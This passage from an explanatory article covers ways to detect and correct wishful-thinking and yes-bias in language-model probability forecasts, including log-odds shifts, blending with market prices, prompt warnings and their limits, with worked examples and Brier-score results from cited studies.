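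Averaging a model's forecast with the one implied by its answer to the opposite question doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In Yuan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites. These scores and the size of the incoherence imply that averaging each pair would have scored about 0.152, no better than the original answer alone. Asking the original question twice and averaging the answers would have scored about 0.146, judging by the gain from asking it ten times.

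The repeated runs also suggest that about 85% of the squared incoherence came from random variation between answers. A user should therefore average several runs before deciding that a model has a yes-bias.

More elaborate corrections for coherence have the same limits. Yuan and colleagues made the smallest changes that would remove every contradiction among the forecasts for a group of related questions, and the Brier score improved by 2.8%. They also show how this can spoil a good forecast. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and, impossibly, a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest correction makes both 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the correction has made an accurate first forecast wrong.

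**Shifting the log-odds.** Removing *b* requires resolved questions that someone has labelled as welcome or unwelcome. The correction works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so that it can never push a forecast below 0 or above 100%:

corrected log-odds = *k* × log-odds of the forecast − *s* × *D*

As before, *D* is +1 for a welcome event and −1 for an unwelcome one. The analyst fits *k* and *s* to the outcomes by logistic regression. The fitted *k* is above 1 if forecasts are too close to 50% and below 1 if they are too extreme, while *s* measures the desirability tilt.

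The remaining tilt in the example is 5 points. If *k* is 1 and all the forecasts are close to 51%, the log-odds are 0.040 for 51% and −0.160 for 46%, so *s* is 0.200. A 70% forecast for a welcome event has log-odds of 0.847. Subtracting 0.200 leaves 0.647, or a probability of 65.6%.

| Original forecast | Corrected, if welcome | Corrected, if unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 23% |
| 51% | 46% | 56% |
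| 70% | 66% | 74% |
| 90% | 88% | 92% |

A coherent pair stays coherent, because 70% for a welcome event becomes 65.6% and 30% for its opposite becomes 34.4%.

Most published corrections have no *D*, so they treat welcome and unwelcome events alike. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system that roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, calls Platt scaling, one such correction, essential for the best performance. The scaling was meant to fix models that hedge towards 50%. But when Yuan and colleagues applied the version with *k* fixed at √3 to GPT-5.1, the Brier score got 1.7% worse. This version turns a forecast of 70% into 81%, which more than triples the error if the event is welcome and its true chance is 65.6%.

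**Blending with a market price.** A model and a market make different mistakes, so an average of the two can beat both. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested this on 856 Kalshi contracts about whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call. A week before each call, GPT-5.1 received the price, recent news and the transcript of the previous call, with instructions to treat the price as a starting point and revise it. The final forecast was:

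blend = 0.7 × market price + 0.3 × model's forecast

In one example, the market said 45% and the model 80%, so the blend was 55.5%.

| Forecast | Brier score | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.1402 | 6.5 points |
| Model, after seeing the price | 0.1470 | 5.1 points |
| Blend | 0.1392 | 6.7 points |

The blend's advantage over the market is tiny and could be chance, especially since the 856 contracts came from only 70 calls. The model helped most when the market was unsure. When the model and the market disagreed about which outcome was more likely, the model was closer to the truth on 17 of 30 contracts priced between 50% and 60%, but on only 1 of 14 priced above 70%. *AIA Forecaster* also found that a blend beat both the market and the paper's own system on a set of 1,610 harder questions.

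Blending a model's forecast with a market price brings back the market's bias in proportion to the market's weight. Suppose traders have pushed a price to 63% when the true chance is 60%, and an unbiased model forecasts 60%. With 70% of the weight on the market, the blend is 62.1%. The error is larger if the model was given the price, as it was in Kim and colleagues' study. If the model keeps half of the market's error, it forecasts 61.5% and the blend rises to 62.6%. To limit the bias, a user can withhold the price from the model and correct the price with its own log-odds shift before blending the two. Users who want accuracy may still accept some bias, since the price often contains information that the model lacks.

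### Warning the model about optimism

The easiest remedy is to tell the model about its bias. Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 in its instructions that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and told it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0.

This may not have reduced any tilt. A model that did what the warning asked would lower its forecasts of good outcomes and raise its forecasts of bad ones. If it did both equally, its mean estimate over the two kinds of question wouldn't change. Cho and Koshiyama don't report the two kinds separately, so several explanations remain possible. The table takes GPT-5.4's averages from a smaller run without the warning and shows how three hypothetical responses to the warning would affect them.

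| Response to the warning | P(good) | P(bad) | Mean estimate | Implied chance of the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 54.2% | 55.5% | 55% | 49% |
| Lower every answer by 3.5 points | 50.7% | 52.0% | 51% | 49% |
| Lower only the good outcomes, by 7 points | 47.2% | 55.5% | 51% | 46% |
| Lower the good and raise the bad by 3.5 points | 50.7% | 59.0% | 55% | 46% |

Lowering every answer reduces the mean as much as lowering only the answers about good outcomes, but it leaves the model just as biased toward good outcomes as before. The real starting mean of 49.5 doesn't match the 55 in the table, so the researchers may have tested the warning on a different mix of questions.

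The paper concludes that the warning removed about a third of GPT-5.4's optimism score of +10. But that score is the sum of the answers to both questions, so lowering every answer by 3.5 points would cut it by 7. The warning could therefore have removed most of the yes-bias and none of the wishful thinking. The scenarios have no right answers, so the test can't show whether either change made the forecasts more accurate.

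A better test would give the model the same warning on resolved questions and compare its signed errors for welcome and unwelcome events. It would also try the opposite warning, that AI systems are too pessimistic. If the second warning raised the forecasts as much as the first lowered them, the model would be following hints rather than correcting a known error. *AIA Forecaster* found that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging, and in the experiments described earlier, people who knew about wishful thinking didn't correct their own.

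### Objections to correcting a tilt

**A correction can overshoot and make the model pessimistic.** The Brier score may not reveal this. When Dai and colleagues lowered every human forecast in their training data by 10 points, the score improved slightly, from 0.126 to 0.125 with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.136 to 0.134 with Llama 3.3-70B. The human forecasts were already good, but 83% of the test questions resolved "no", so lower forecasts tended to score better. An analyst should therefore check the signed errors for each kind of event on questions not used to fit the correction.

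A correction based on too few questions can also overshoot by chance. With a standard deviation of about 45 points per event, 100 independent events measure *b* with a standard error of 4.5 points. Correcting a true 5-point tilt in full reduces the expected squared error only if the estimate rests on more than about 81 events. A safer choice is to apply part of the correction:

share to apply = *b*² ÷ (*b*² + standard error²)

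For an estimated tilt of 5 points from 100 events, the share is 55%, so the analyst would correct by about 2.8 points.

**Whether an outcome is desirable depends on whom you ask.** A new runway may please an airline and dismay the people who live beside it. This disagreement is a strong objection to correcting *b* on such questions, and the analyst should leave these questions out when fitting *s* and set *D* to zero when applying it. The objection doesn't affect *c*, because the analyst can check that the forecast is the same for the airline and its neighbours without deciding whether the runway is good.

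**Good outcomes are more likely in some fields.** Most routine operations succeed, so predicting that they will succeed isn't wishful. A model may give high probabilities to good outcomes as long as they happen that often, because the aim is a signed error of zero. A correction fitted in one field can cause errors in another. For example, the shift fitted above would lower a correct 80% chance that a treatment works to 77%. An analyst with enough data should fit each field separately. With less data, the analyst can move each field's estimate part of the way towards the overall one.

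**A correction fitted on short-term questions may fail on long-term ones.** Corrections can fail even after a smaller change, such as a move to a different forecasting site. Dai and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to Qwen3-32B's forecasts on Metaculus and Polymarket questions. On later questions from the same sites, the Brier score improved from 0.158 to 0.142. On Kalshi questions, it worsened from 0.238 to 0.251, and the average calibration error rose from 9.7 to 14.8 points. Their own small model, which uses the question as well as the forecast, improved both figures on Kalshi, to 0.228 and 5.9 points. A correction that uses the question may therefore carry over better than a fixed formula.

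For long-term questions, an analyst can fit *s* separately to forecasts made a month, six months and two years ahead. If *s* grows with the time to resolution, the short-term figure is probably too small for a question about 2045, though nobody can say by how much. The analyst should then publish both the original and the corrected forecast.

### Choosing a remedy

The table assumes that the user has already left any personal wish out of the prompt.

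| Situation | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model, with thousands of varied resolved questions | Reward outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and compare the result with a simple output correction | A tilt on kinds of question that rarely resolve |
| Training a model, with few similar resolved questions but active markets | Mix prices and outcomes, and cap the weight on prices | The price's tilt times its weight |
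| Training on human forecasts that record what people wanted | Give both sides equal weight, and add copies with the user's wish reversed | Any wish that both sides share, and any difference in how biased they are |
| Using a finished model, with no resolved questions | Average several runs of the question and of its opposite | The whole tilt towards welcome outcomes |
| Using a finished model, with several hundred labelled and resolved questions | Do the same, then apply part of the fitted log-odds shift | Errors in new fields |
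| Wanting the most accurate forecast on a question with an active market | Blend the model with the price, giving the price most of the weight | Most of the price's tilt |
| Wanting a forecast free of traders' wishes | Hide the price from the model and don't blend | The model's own tilt, and a worse Brier score |
| Forecasting decades ahead | Publish the original and corrected forecasts together | An unknown tilt that may exceed the correction |
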